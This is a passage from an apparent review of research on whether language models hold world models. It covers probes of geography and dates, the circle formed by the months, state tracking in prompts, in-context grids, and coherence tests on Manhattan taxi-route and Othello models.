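| GloVe, average over words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average over words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
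| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

On year of death, the difference in $R^2$ between the article vectors and Llama-2 is so small that it could be due to chance. On coordinates, the article vectors match Pythia's $R^2$, but Pythia's median error is less than half as large. $R^2$ depends on squared errors, so a few places put on the wrong continent can outweigh many accurate predictions. The predictions from Pythia are apparently fairly accurate for most places and very wrong for a few, while those from the article vectors are imprecise for almost all of them.

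Barenholtz supplies the correct article for each name, whereas a language model has to work out from the name alone which place or person it refers to. The article vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Barenholtz therefore does not treat the comparison with a transformer as fair. The vectors show that fixed associations can support most of the probe's accuracy once someone has identified the right place or person.

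In another experiment, Barenholtz tested how much of the information in Llama-2 overlaps with the static word vectors by removing from the activations everything that a linear function of those vectors could predict. This removed at most a third of the variation in the activations, but the $R^2$ for coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, even with a new probe. Removing the same amount of variation in random directions made almost no difference.

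### How a high $R^2$ can hide a poor map

A probe can reach a high $R^2$ on world coordinates with very little information about where places are within a country. An example uses two cities in Italy and two in Nigeria, with approximate latitudes in degrees north. One set of predictions puts each city at the average latitude of its country's two cities. The other reverses north and south within each country.

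| City | True latitude | Average for the country | Order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan | 45 | 43 | 41 |
| Naples | 41 | 43 | 45 |
| Kano | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Lagos | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| **$R^2$** | | **0.98** | **0.91** |

The average of the four true latitudes is 26, and the squared distances from it add up to 1,182. The squared errors of the reversed predictions add up to 104, so $R^2$ is $1 - 104/1182$, or 0.91. This matches Llama-2-70B's score on world places, even though the map is upside down within both countries. The countries are so far apart in latitude that the order within them hardly affects the score.

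The same is true of the real dataset. Barenholtz found that predicting each place's position from its true country alone, using that country's average position, gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than every language model in the comparison. For historical figures, the century of death alone gives an $R^2$ that rounds to 1.00.

Barenholtz therefore measured order within countries separately, by subtracting each country's average from both the predictions and the true values and correlating the remainders. Over all the test places that GloVe covers, the correlation for latitude was 0.35 with Llama-2-7B, 0.20 with Pythia and 0.06 with GloVe. For longitude, the three figures were 0.23, 0.12 and 0.05. For the order of people within a century, no method had a correlation above 0.14. Most of Llama-2's advantage over the static vectors thus comes from putting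 places in the right country and people in the right century. Richer word associations could also produce this advantage, since places in one country share a language and institutions, and people in one century share events.

The original probe's low correlations within countries understate what Llama-2 encodes about location. Training a probe to reduce total squared error does little to make it order places correctly within a country. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that could be predicted from the country alone and trained a new probe on the rest. Its correlations within countries were much higher, at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When Barenholtz also removed what the static vectors encode beyond the country, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore encodes a fair amount of local geography that a linear function of these static vectors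 doesn't capture. For historical figures, the new probe still ordered deaths within a century very weakly, with a correlation of 0.13.

### Missing continents and unseen dates

A random split gives the probe training examples from nearly every country. Barenholtz made the test harder by leaving out one continent at a time, training on the other four and predicting coordinates in the fifth. Every method failed, with an $R^2$ below zero for both coordinates. Llama-2-7B scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both on random splits.

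The errors varied widely between continents. Llama-2's median error in longitude was 153 degrees when the Americas were missing from the training data, but 17 degrees when Africa was missing, perhaps because the data still included places both east and west of Africa.

Barenholtz ran a similar test on historical figures, leaving out one of five periods at a time. Llama-2 ($R^2$ of 0.19) and Pythia (0.11) did slightly better than guessing the average, while all the static vectors did worse than guessing the average. This is a small advantage for the language models on the kind of test where a real timeline should help.

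Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, found a similar limit without training a probe. They used commercial embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. To build a latitude axis, they took pairs of places at opposite extremes, subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair, and added up the differences. They then ranked other places by how closely their embeddings aligned with that axis.

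With only two pairs of places for each axis, the rankings had a correlation of 0.80 with latitude and 0.94 with longitude. A method with so few examples cannot memorise the positions of countries as a probe can, so the embeddings must contain a rough geographic order. The method also made some odd mistakes, such as placing the Statue of Liberty far from New York, possibly because it has replicas around the world or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

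The method also put presidential speeches and daily news in roughly chronological order, but only for dates between the examples that defined the axis. An axis built from earlier news did not reliably order later news, and one built from later news failed on earlier news. Feuerstein and colleagues infer that the axis follows changes in topics over a particular period rather than representing time in general. They did not compare the results with static word vectors, so simple word associations might account for much of the order.

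### Why the months form a circle

Language models represent some sequences in regular shapes. For example, the activations for the twelve months form a circle in calendar order when plotted along the two directions in which they vary most. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives this shape from how often words occur together.

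They start with a matrix whose entry for words $i$ and $j$ is approximately

$$M_{ij} = \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the two words occur near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their overall frequencies. The entry is zero if the words occur together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they occur together more often. Methods such as Word2Vec choose vectors whose dot products approximate this matrix, and the best vectors are built from its main components. A component is a pattern of values $v$, one per word, that the matrix only rescales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$. The larger $\lambda$ is, the more the pattern contributes to the vectors.

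Now suppose that the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar. Karkada and colleagues found this to be nearly true in Wikipedia. Write $C(d)$ for the association between months $d$ steps apart, and number the months from 0 for January to 11 for December. One possible pattern is a wave that completes one cycle a year, with the value $\cos(30^\circ j)$ for month $j$. For month $i$, the months $d$ steps after and $d$ steps before it together contribute

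$$C(d)\left[\cos(30^\circ(i+d)) + \cos(30^\circ(i-d))\right] = 2\,C(d)\cos(30^\circ d)\,\cos(30^\circ i)$$

Every pair of months contributes a multiple of $\cos(30^\circ i)$, which is the value that month $i$ already had. The matrix therefore only rescales the wave, by

$$\lambda = C(0) + 2\sum_{d=1}^{5} C(d)\cos(30^\circ d) - C(6)$$

The first term comes from the month itself, and the last comes from the single month that is six months away. The same calculation with a sine wave gives the same $\lambda$. Each month thus has one coordinate proportional to $\cos(30^\circ i)$ and another proportional to $\sin(30^\circ i)$, which spaces the twelve months evenly around a circle.

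Waves with two or more cycles a year are also components, but they matter less if the association between months weakens as they get further apart. Suppose the association falls by one with each month of separation, from 6 for a month with itself to 0 for months half a year apart. The yearly cosine and sine waves then each have a $\lambda$ of 14.9. The next largest values are 2 and 1.1, for waves with three and five cycles a year. One more component gives all the months the same value, so it does not affect their arrangement. The circle formed by the yearly waves accounts for about 83% of the variation among the months.

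The circle does not depend on the months appearing together in text. Karkada and colleagues replaced the associations between months with zeros, as if months occurred together only by chance, and recomputed the vectors from a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words are seasonal, so "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The time of year acts as a hidden variable that influences many words, and the vectors recover it from its combined effects on them.

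The same reasoning applies to years and places. Years form an open curve instead of a closed loop. In the vectors computed from Wikipedia, this curve has small kinks at the two world wars. For the 48 contiguous US states, the main components change gradually across the map, both in static word vectors and in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. In Gemma, the researchers had to leave out the largest component, which separated states with two-token names from the rest.

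This also explains why linear probes can read coordinates. A weighted sum of enough waves can approximate a straight line, and hence a latitude or a year, over the range of the data. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for evenly spaced words on a repeating grid, the error shrinks as the probe uses more components. The waves may also explain the failures on missing continents. Waves fitted to a straight line over part of the map need not follow that line elsewhere, so a probe could fail there even if the model's own map were complete.

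The theory does not cover everything that language models do, because its proofs concern static word vectors, which cannot adapt to context. The static vector for "May" sits away from the circle because the word is also a common verb. In Gemma, if the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, its vector moves back towards its proper place from layer to layer.

### A map made of word associations

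A static vector summarises which words occur near which others, so Barenholtz concludes that these decoding results do not distinguish a representation of the world from word associations, but also that they do not show that language models lack world models. The largest transformer in the comparison had 7 billion weights, and a larger one might have a better map. The comparison also covers only what probes can decode, so it leaves out causal tests such as the edits to Othello boards.

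The word-association and map explanations can both be true. Words occur together in geographic patterns because people write about a world in which nearby places share rivers, wars and weather. A method that compresses those patterns into two coordinates has recovered a real feature of that world. The experiment with the months is good evidence for this view, because the circle remained after the researchers removed the facts about which months occur together. If the circle had depended on a list of those facts, it would have disappeared.

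However, the recovered map need not be of the real world. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth's cities. The text's statistics reflect a map that Tolkien had in mind. For a next-token predictor, that map is still part of the process that produced the text, but the result shows that such a map can be recovered from consistent description alone.

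A map recovered from word associations can therefore be part of a world model, but it is not yet a world model in the sense the Othello experiments tested. The locations of cities stay the same across texts, so a network can store them in its weights. The colour of a disc in Othello depends on the order of the moves so far, and averaging one fixed vector per move would discard that order. Static vectors are therefore a serious rival explanation for Gurnee and Tegmark's maps, but a very poor one for the board representation inside Othello-GPT.

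How Llama-2 uses its map remains uncertain. A convincing experiment would change the encoded location of a city but not its name, then ask the model about the city's climate, time zone and distance from other cities. If the model uses a map, all the answers should change to fit the new location. Chen and colleagues came closest when they edited GPT-Neo's activations for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. A classifier trained to read the country from the last layer then gave higher scores to Argentina and Brazil and lower ones to Japan and China, but the change was too small to alter the classifier's answer.

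## Situations described in a prompt: information encoded but not used

Many facts in a story, such as who is carrying a key, hold only within that story and change as it goes on. A model has to work these facts out afresh for each text, unlike the location of a city.

### Beakers, chests and keys

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked in two language models, BART and T5, for facts about the situation a text describes. Suppose a text adventure reads: "The chest holds nothing but an old key. You pick up the key." The player now has the key, and the chest is empty, although the second sentence doesn't mention it. Whether the key fits any door is still unknown. A next sentence in which the player takes an apple from the chest would contradict the story so far.

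BART and T5 had learned from general text, mainly by restoring missing pieces. Li, Nye and Andreas trained them further to continue two kinds of text. One listed the contents of several beakers of coloured liquid, followed by people's instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The other consisted of transcripts from a simple text adventure. The models never received a description of the state after each step.

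Linear probes then classified statements such as "the second beaker has 2 red" as true or false, with "unknown" as a third option in the adventure. The table gives the percentage of objects for which the probes classified every statement correctly, and the percentage of texts for which they did so for every object. For the adventure, "objects" includes pairs of objects.

| Basis for the classification | Beakers: objects | Beakers: whole texts | Adventure: objects | Adventure: whole texts |
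|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| T5 without the further training | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Network with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Most frequent final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

Many objects never change, which inflates the scores for single objects. For the beakers, T5 scores only about 13 points higher than a baseline that assumes nothing happened. Its advantage is clearer in the scores for whole texts, although the probe still gets something wrong in about 86% of the beaker texts and 46% of the adventure texts. Most of what the probe can read comes from training on general text, since T5 does fairly well without the further training.

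A 2022 thesis, *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, objected that a model might not use a state that a probe can extract. Li, Nye and Andreas had partly addressed this by editing a model's activations. They wrote two texts that opened with the same list of beakers. The first text ended with an instruction to empty the first beaker, and the second with an instruction to empty the second beaker. They then replaced the activations for the second beaker's description in the first text with those from the second text. If the model uses this information, it should now treat both beakers as empty and generate no instructions to drain, pour or mix their contents.

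After the edit, 75.4% of T5's instructions were consistent with two empty beakers, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts. For BART, the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%. The models therefore use something in the transplanted activations. But the transplant included everything they had computed about the beaker, whereas the Othello edits changed only what a probe decoded as a disc's colour. The transplanted activations might record an instruction to empty the beaker without representing its contents.

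### Boxes and a tag for removed objects

BART and T5 process the whole input in both directions before generating any output, so their activations for a beaker's opening description can reflect later instructions. Most current language models read only from left to right, so they must either carry an updated state forward or work it out when asked about it.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested this with prompts that describe the contents of seven boxes, then describe objects being added, removed or moved. Each prompt ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". At the end of the prompt, linear probes on CodeLlama-13B for whether an object was in the named box were nearly 90% accurate, where chance is 50%. Probes for which box each mentioned object was in stayed below 30%, where chance is about 12%. The model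 apparently gathered the relevant facts once the prompt named a box, instead of keeping track of every box. It seemed to combine those facts in parallel rather than apply the changes one after another across layers.

The model handles removal by tagging the removed object's name, which makes that object a less likely answer for any box. This shortcut gives the right result in the original test because each object occurs only once. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three other cases. The table shows how often the model wrongly left the object out of its answer.

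| Prompt | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat from Box 0 when it is in Box 3, then ask about Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Remove a pill from one box, then ask about another box that also has a pill | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from one box, put it in another, then ask about the second | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag brought the missing object back in 59–74% of the failures of the first two kinds. A probe at the box number could also detect that an object had been removed from that particular box. The model needs this information to avoid the errors, but erasing it there did not bring removed objects back.

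### A grid learned from a walk

In these tests, the words keep their usual meanings. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, investigated whether a model can represent a structure that exists only in the prompt. They arranged 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid and generated random walks, in which each word is followed by one of its horizontal or vertical neighbours. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, received only the list of words. A smaller grid might look like this:

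```
apple   rock   lamp
river   city   coin
math    wing   bell
```

One walk on it is "apple rock city river math wing bell", after which the next word must be "coin" or "wing". On the full grid, the probability the model assigns to valid next words rises to about 90% after roughly 1,000 words. Park and colleagues averaged the activations for each word and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With enough context, the plotted words formed the grid. The grid appeared shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, so they inferred that the model reorganises its representations and that the new arrangement enables it to predict the next word.

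*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) proposes a simpler mechanism. An induction circuit applies the rule that if B followed A earlier in the text, B is likely to follow it again. Some of its attention heads bring in the previous token, and others find what came after earlier occurrences of the current one. Consecutive tokens in a walk are always neighbours, so copying earlier pairs always gives a valid step. Switching off the 32 strongest heads of the second type cut accuracy from about 90% to 40%, though the grid was still visible in the activations. Switching off 32 random heads left accuracy at 85%.

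Copying could also produce the grid as a by-product, because heads that bring in the previous token mix each word's activations with those of a neighbour. Arditi gave each word a random vector $e_i$ and mixed in the average of its neighbours' vectors once:

$$e_i' = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. A plot of the new vectors showed the grid. This doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to appear in Llama.

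The grid may be a by-product that the model still uses. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the three directions that contained most of the grid pattern, and accuracy fell from 89% to 70%. Removing three random directions had no effect. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, computed the average difference between activations on a grid and on a ring, and added it to the activations while the model processed a walk on the ring. This shifted the model's predictions about 45% of the way towards those for the grid, while control vectors had almost no effect. They conclude that the model uses copying and a representation of the graph in parallel.

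### Two tasks that need the grid

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can use such a structure for anything beyond continuing the walk. They tested OLMo-2-13B and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion weights) on grids and lines of 16 and 25 words. The activations generally came to match these layouts too.

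The first task, predicting the next word, had two versions. In one, the walk began the model's own response, and the model continued it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, so several formatting tokens separated it from the prediction. The models reliably gave a valid word in the first version but struggled in the second, although their activations during the walk matched the layout about equally well in both. Longer walks did not help. An induction circuit would be expected to produce this gap because it looks up what followed the current token earlier in the text, and once the walk has ended, the current token is no longer a word on the grid.

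The second task, adaptive world modelling, adds examples of a rule after the walk. On the small grid above, the examples might pair "apple" with "math" and "rock" with "wing". The rule is to go two steps down, so the answer for "lamp" is "bell". The words in these pairs never occur next to each other in the walk, so the model cannot copy the answer from it. Other rules were to go one step down, or two down and one across.

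All four models did poorly. On grids, their best scores were about 40%, on the 16-word grid with the one-step and two-step rules. For one-step rules, picking a random neighbour from the walk would score 31–33% on grids and 52–53% on lines. When Lepori and colleagues stated each word's coordinates in the prompt, some models scored above 75% on the 16-word grid, so difficulty in learning the rule cannot explain all the errors.

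They also found that the activations for the same words matched the grid less well in the examples than during the walk. The model only partly reproduces the grid it formed during the walk where the task needs it, so its failure is not purely a failure to use encoded information.

Four reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, did better on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates. When asked, they could usually describe the layout as a four-by-four or five-by-five grid. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning to 128 tokens lowered its scores, but removing Flash's reasoning sometimes raised Flash's scores sharply.

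### Deployable and inert representations

Lepori and colleagues call a representation deployable in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response there. Otherwise it is inert in that context, even if a probe can decode it. A representation is flexibly deployable if the model can also use it in contexts other than the one that produced it. Lepori and colleagues argue that a model whose representations are inert has no world model of the situation in its prompt.

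A probe alone cannot show whether a representation is deployable or inert, and even a successful edit shows only that the model uses the representation in the task tested. The Othello edits show that the board representation is deployable for choosing legal moves, which is Othello-GPT's only task. The same problem arises in neuroscience. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that researchers can decode the category of a seen object from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of these parts predict how people categorise it.

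By the same definition, failure on one task does not make a representation inert everywhere. The grid that did not help with two-step rules still contributed to next-word prediction in Ransome's experiment. Use can also depend on the layer. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) found that a model encodes a conversation partner's expertise in its early layers, but that this affects the output only past the network's midpoint. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) argues that examples can get models to use such representations. This doesn't always work, since Lepori and colleagues' models still did poorly after three solved rounds of the task.

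A model may also fail to use a representation because it relies on competing information instead. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied dialogues in which a user changes a preference, for instance from gluten-free to Mediterranean meals. The models sometimes answered with the old preference. In those cases, a linear probe still gave the current preference an average probability of 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 3–6% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Qwen's attention favoured the old values more when it failed. A small change that redirected attention to the current value corrected most of these errors in several families of models and left nearly all the correct answers unchanged.

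### State tracking in current models

A model that writes down each intermediate state can read it back later, so it doesn't have to compute a long chain of changes in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could track states, especially when they wrote out their reasoning, while older models often failed after some number of steps. When a model reasons in writing, part of its world model is in the text it writes, and a probe of a single pass would miss that part.

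Reasoning does not remove the difficulty. In *Grid-Bench*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave six models the contents of a grid of about 250 cells, explicit rules, and a list of events such as moving objects or growing a region. The models could reason at length but had no tools. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the complete final grid correctly 95% of the time after one event, but only 13% after 64. Over all tests with 8 to 64 events, it was right 41% of the time, Claude 5 Sonnet 26%, and the other four models 3–7%. A single wrong cell counted as failure, and after 16 events most of GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong grids had at most five wrong cells.

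Guo and colleagues also tested warehouse and software logs in which 2,048 operations move items among 16 slots. GPT-5.6 Sol was right about what a slot held after these operations in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, with nine of Opus's answers cut off at the length limit. Both were right in all 40 cases when the prompt gave the final state directly. In *EnvSimBench* (2026), seven models with reasoning switched on predicted the state of an environment after an action. They were right 99–100% of the time when the action changed nothing and 19–25% when it changed something.

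Models do much better on ordinary stories. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) found that even models with fewer than a billion weights can follow the people and objects in a narrative, and that large enough models are more accurate than human readers. Both make more mistakes as the situation becomes more complex. Few people could follow 2,048 warehouse operations without taking notes, although the reasoning models could take notes.

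## Manhattan taxi rides: valid directions from an incoherent map

A network can encode and use a state yet treat it differently depending on the history that led to it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, designed tests for this kind of incoherence and applied them to models trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models almost always gave legal turns, but the tests suggested that none of them had recovered the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later looked inside the best of these models and found an accurate map. The model fails mainly because it loses track of its position on that map.

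### States that look alike for a while

The tests apply to any world that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. Such an automaton has a finite number of states and a table that, for every state and token, either gives the next state or marks the token as illegal. In Othello, a state is the board position and the player to move, and the rules of the game determine the table.

According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, for any two different states of the smallest automaton for a world, at least one continuation is legal from one state and illegal from the other. But the shortest such continuation may be long, so a test that checks only the next token can miss a large difference between two states.

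Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a variant of the game Connect 4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full, and each column holds 1,000 discs. The state is the number of discs in each column, and the only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. Now take a model that ignores the board and always gives each column a probability of one seventh. Of the 1,001 possible heights of a column, 1,000 leave room for another disc, so the share of states with no full column is

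$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993$$

Every move is legal in all of these states, so the model produces valid moves in over 99% of states without representing anything about the game.

The error appears in a longer continuation. Suppose that column 3 holds 996 discs on one board and 997 on another, and that the other columns are empty. Both boards allow the same sequences of up to three moves, but only the first allows four more discs in column 3. The model gives those four moves the same probability on both boards.

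Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the automaton if and only if, after every history, it gives positive probability to all the legal tokens and no others. The Connect 4 example shows that a model can come very close to meeting this standard when judged on single tokens and still be far from recovering the states.

### Compression and distinction

To compare a model with the automaton, Vafa and colleagues say the model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in the continuation a probability above a threshold, usually 1%. They take two histories and collect the continuations that are legal after the first but not the second, each cut off at the token where the difference appears. This set is the true boundary, $B$. The model's boundary, $\hat{B}$, is the corresponding set of continuations that the model accepts after the first history but not the second.

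Let $D$ be all the continuations, of any length, that are legal after the first history only, and $\hat{D}$ all those that the model accepts after the first history only. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap \hat{D}|}{|B|} \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|\hat{B} \cap D|}{|\hat{B}|}$$

Recall is the share of the real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

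The distinction test uses two histories that lead to different states. Suppose two taxis are at different corners, and the true boundary consists of "east" and "north, north". If the model accepts "east" for only the first taxi but "north, north" for both, its recall is one half. If the model's own boundary contains "east", "south" and "north, west", its precision is one third, because only "east" is a real difference between the corners.

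The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state, such as "north, east" and "east, north" when both routes end at the same corner and the taxis have the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one is also legal after the other, so the true boundary is empty and only precision applies. A pair scores 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both histories, and 0 if it accepts a continuation such as "north, west" after only one. The average score is the share of pairs that pass.

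A model has too many possible continuations to check, so Vafa and colleagues tested compression by sampling 30 complete continuations after the first history. The pair of histories failed if any token in any of those continuations had a probability below the threshold after the second history.

### Three kinds of taxi ride

Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin and a destination, followed by a list of moves in eight compass directions and a token that ends the ride. The sequence doesn't name the intersections along the way. The researchers built three training sets:

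- **Shortest paths:** 2.9 million rides, which follow the shortest route between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi trips from 2014.
- **Noisy shortest paths:** 31 million rides between such points, which follow the shortest route after the researchers lengthened the streets by random amounts to imitate traffic.
- **Random walks:** 91 million rides that start at a random intersection and take random legal turns, with the place where the walk ends given as the destination.

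They trained transformers from scratch on each set. The model they studied for shortest paths had 89 million weights, and the models for the other two sets had 1.5 billion each. The models produced valid routes for 96–99% of new pairs of origins and destinations from the test sets. The shortest-path model found the shortest route 97% of the time.

The table compares two older tests with the new ones. The location probe is a linear probe for the current intersection.

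| Training data | Next turn legal | Location probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models look excellent on the older tests. On the new tests, the two models trained on shortest paths do badly throughout, while the random-walk model distinguishes different states almost perfectly but fails on half the pairs of histories that lead to the same state. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next token after each pair, the random-walk model passed every time, so its errors appear only further along the continuations.

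### False streets and detours

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. They sampled 6,400 pairs of origins and destinations from across Manhattan and had each model generate a route for every pair. An algorithm placed the intersections at their true locations and added real streets as long as a route was legal. When a route made an illegal move, the algorithm invented the street that kept the rest of the route legal for longest.

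The map for the random-walk model included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. Occasional errors by a model with an accurate map might also produce such streets. To test this, the researchers took correct routes and relabelled a random turn in 20% of them, matching the share of the model's routes that were invalid. The resulting map was much closer to the real one than the model's map was.

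The control rules out isolated random errors, but a model with an intact map could still lose track of its position and make a series of turns that would be legal somewhere else. The algorithm would draw false streets from those turns too.

The detour test shows why incoherence matters in practice. As a model generated a route, the researchers swapped each turn, with a fixed probability, for a randomly chosen legal one from which the destination could still be reached. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

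| Training data | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The drop from 0.99 to 0.69 suggests that a single unexpected turn was usually enough to make a route invalid. Shortest-path rides average about 38 moves, so when each turn has a 1% chance of replacement, roughly two thirds of rides contain no detour, and about the same share stayed valid. The random-walk model was far more robust. Even when the researchers replaced 75% of its turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, 51% of its routes were valid.

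### Othello again, and the value of varied data

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The compression test used different openings that lead to the same board, and the detours replaced the network's moves with random legal ones.

| Training data | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games, 1% of moves replaced | Valid games, 10% replaced |
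|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.05 |

The network trained on random games, in which board edits had worked well, also passes the coherence tests. The network trained on championship games fails them, although its next moves are usually legal in ordinary games.

The compression score of zero may understate what the network learned. Human players choose moves according to their skill and style, and an opening gives evidence of both. A perfect predictor of human games might therefore predict different moves from the same board, depending on how the game reached it. Karvonen's chess networks estimated the players' skill, so they probably did this too. The detour results are harder to explain this way, because the network played an illegal move in nearly every game when 10% of moves were replaced.

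Varied data probably helps because it shows each state after many different histories and before many different moves. A network that stored each history separately would have to relearn the same legal moves for each one. Training on shortest paths also gives a network little reason to distinguish illegal turns from legal turns that lead the wrong way, since neither appears in the data and the network predicts well by giving both almost no probability.

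The random Othello set was also far larger than the championship set, so that comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The taxi models give better evidence. The noisy shortest-path model was as large as the random-walk model and trained on more tokens, about 8.4 billion over five passes compared with 4.7 billion in one. It still did far worse, though its training data contained only a third as many different rides.

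In chess, training on random games did not clearly help. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, had an adversary play white against each of their models. On each turn, the adversary chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. It forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a model trained on 10 million random games, and in just under 40% against one trained on 16 million human games.

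Part of the second model's advantage came from familiar positions. When its games began with 30 random moves by each side, the adversary succeeded 86% of the time, but the model still failed less often than the one trained on random games.

### Three people in three seats

Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models of the time on a seating puzzle with three people and three seats. A state is the set of arrangements that fit all the statements so far, and a new statement is valid if it fits at least one of those arrangements. For example, "Ann is in seat 1 and Ben is in seat 2" leads to the same state as "Ben is in seat 2 and Cat is in seat 3", so a coherent model should accept the same further statements after either.

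The researchers could not sample long continuations from these models, so they asked them directly whether a further statement was possible and let them reason in writing before answering. The solving column shows accuracy on puzzles whose statements determined the whole arrangement.

| Model | Solving the puzzle | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
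| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle but passed the compression test for only 21% of states. The puzzle has just six possible arrangements, so limited capacity is not a plausible explanation. But to pass, a model had to answer consistently about five further statements. If its two answers about each statement agreed 73% of the time, independently of the other statements, it would score $0.73^5$, or about 0.21. GPT-4's score is therefore consistent with either moderate unreliability on each question or no usable representation of the seats.

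These results are for models from 2024 or earlier. *RiddleBench* (2025) found that somewhat newer models still struggled with harder seating puzzles. They often placed the first few people correctly, then broke an early condition when placing a later person. The best model solved 69% of the benchmark's puzzles of all kinds. That score measures accuracy rather than coherence, and it is too old to be much evidence about the models of late 2026.

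### How much the scores depend on the test

The taxi results depend heavily on the 1% threshold. Vafa and colleagues repeated the tests with other thresholds on smaller samples, so the new values for 1% differ slightly from those above.

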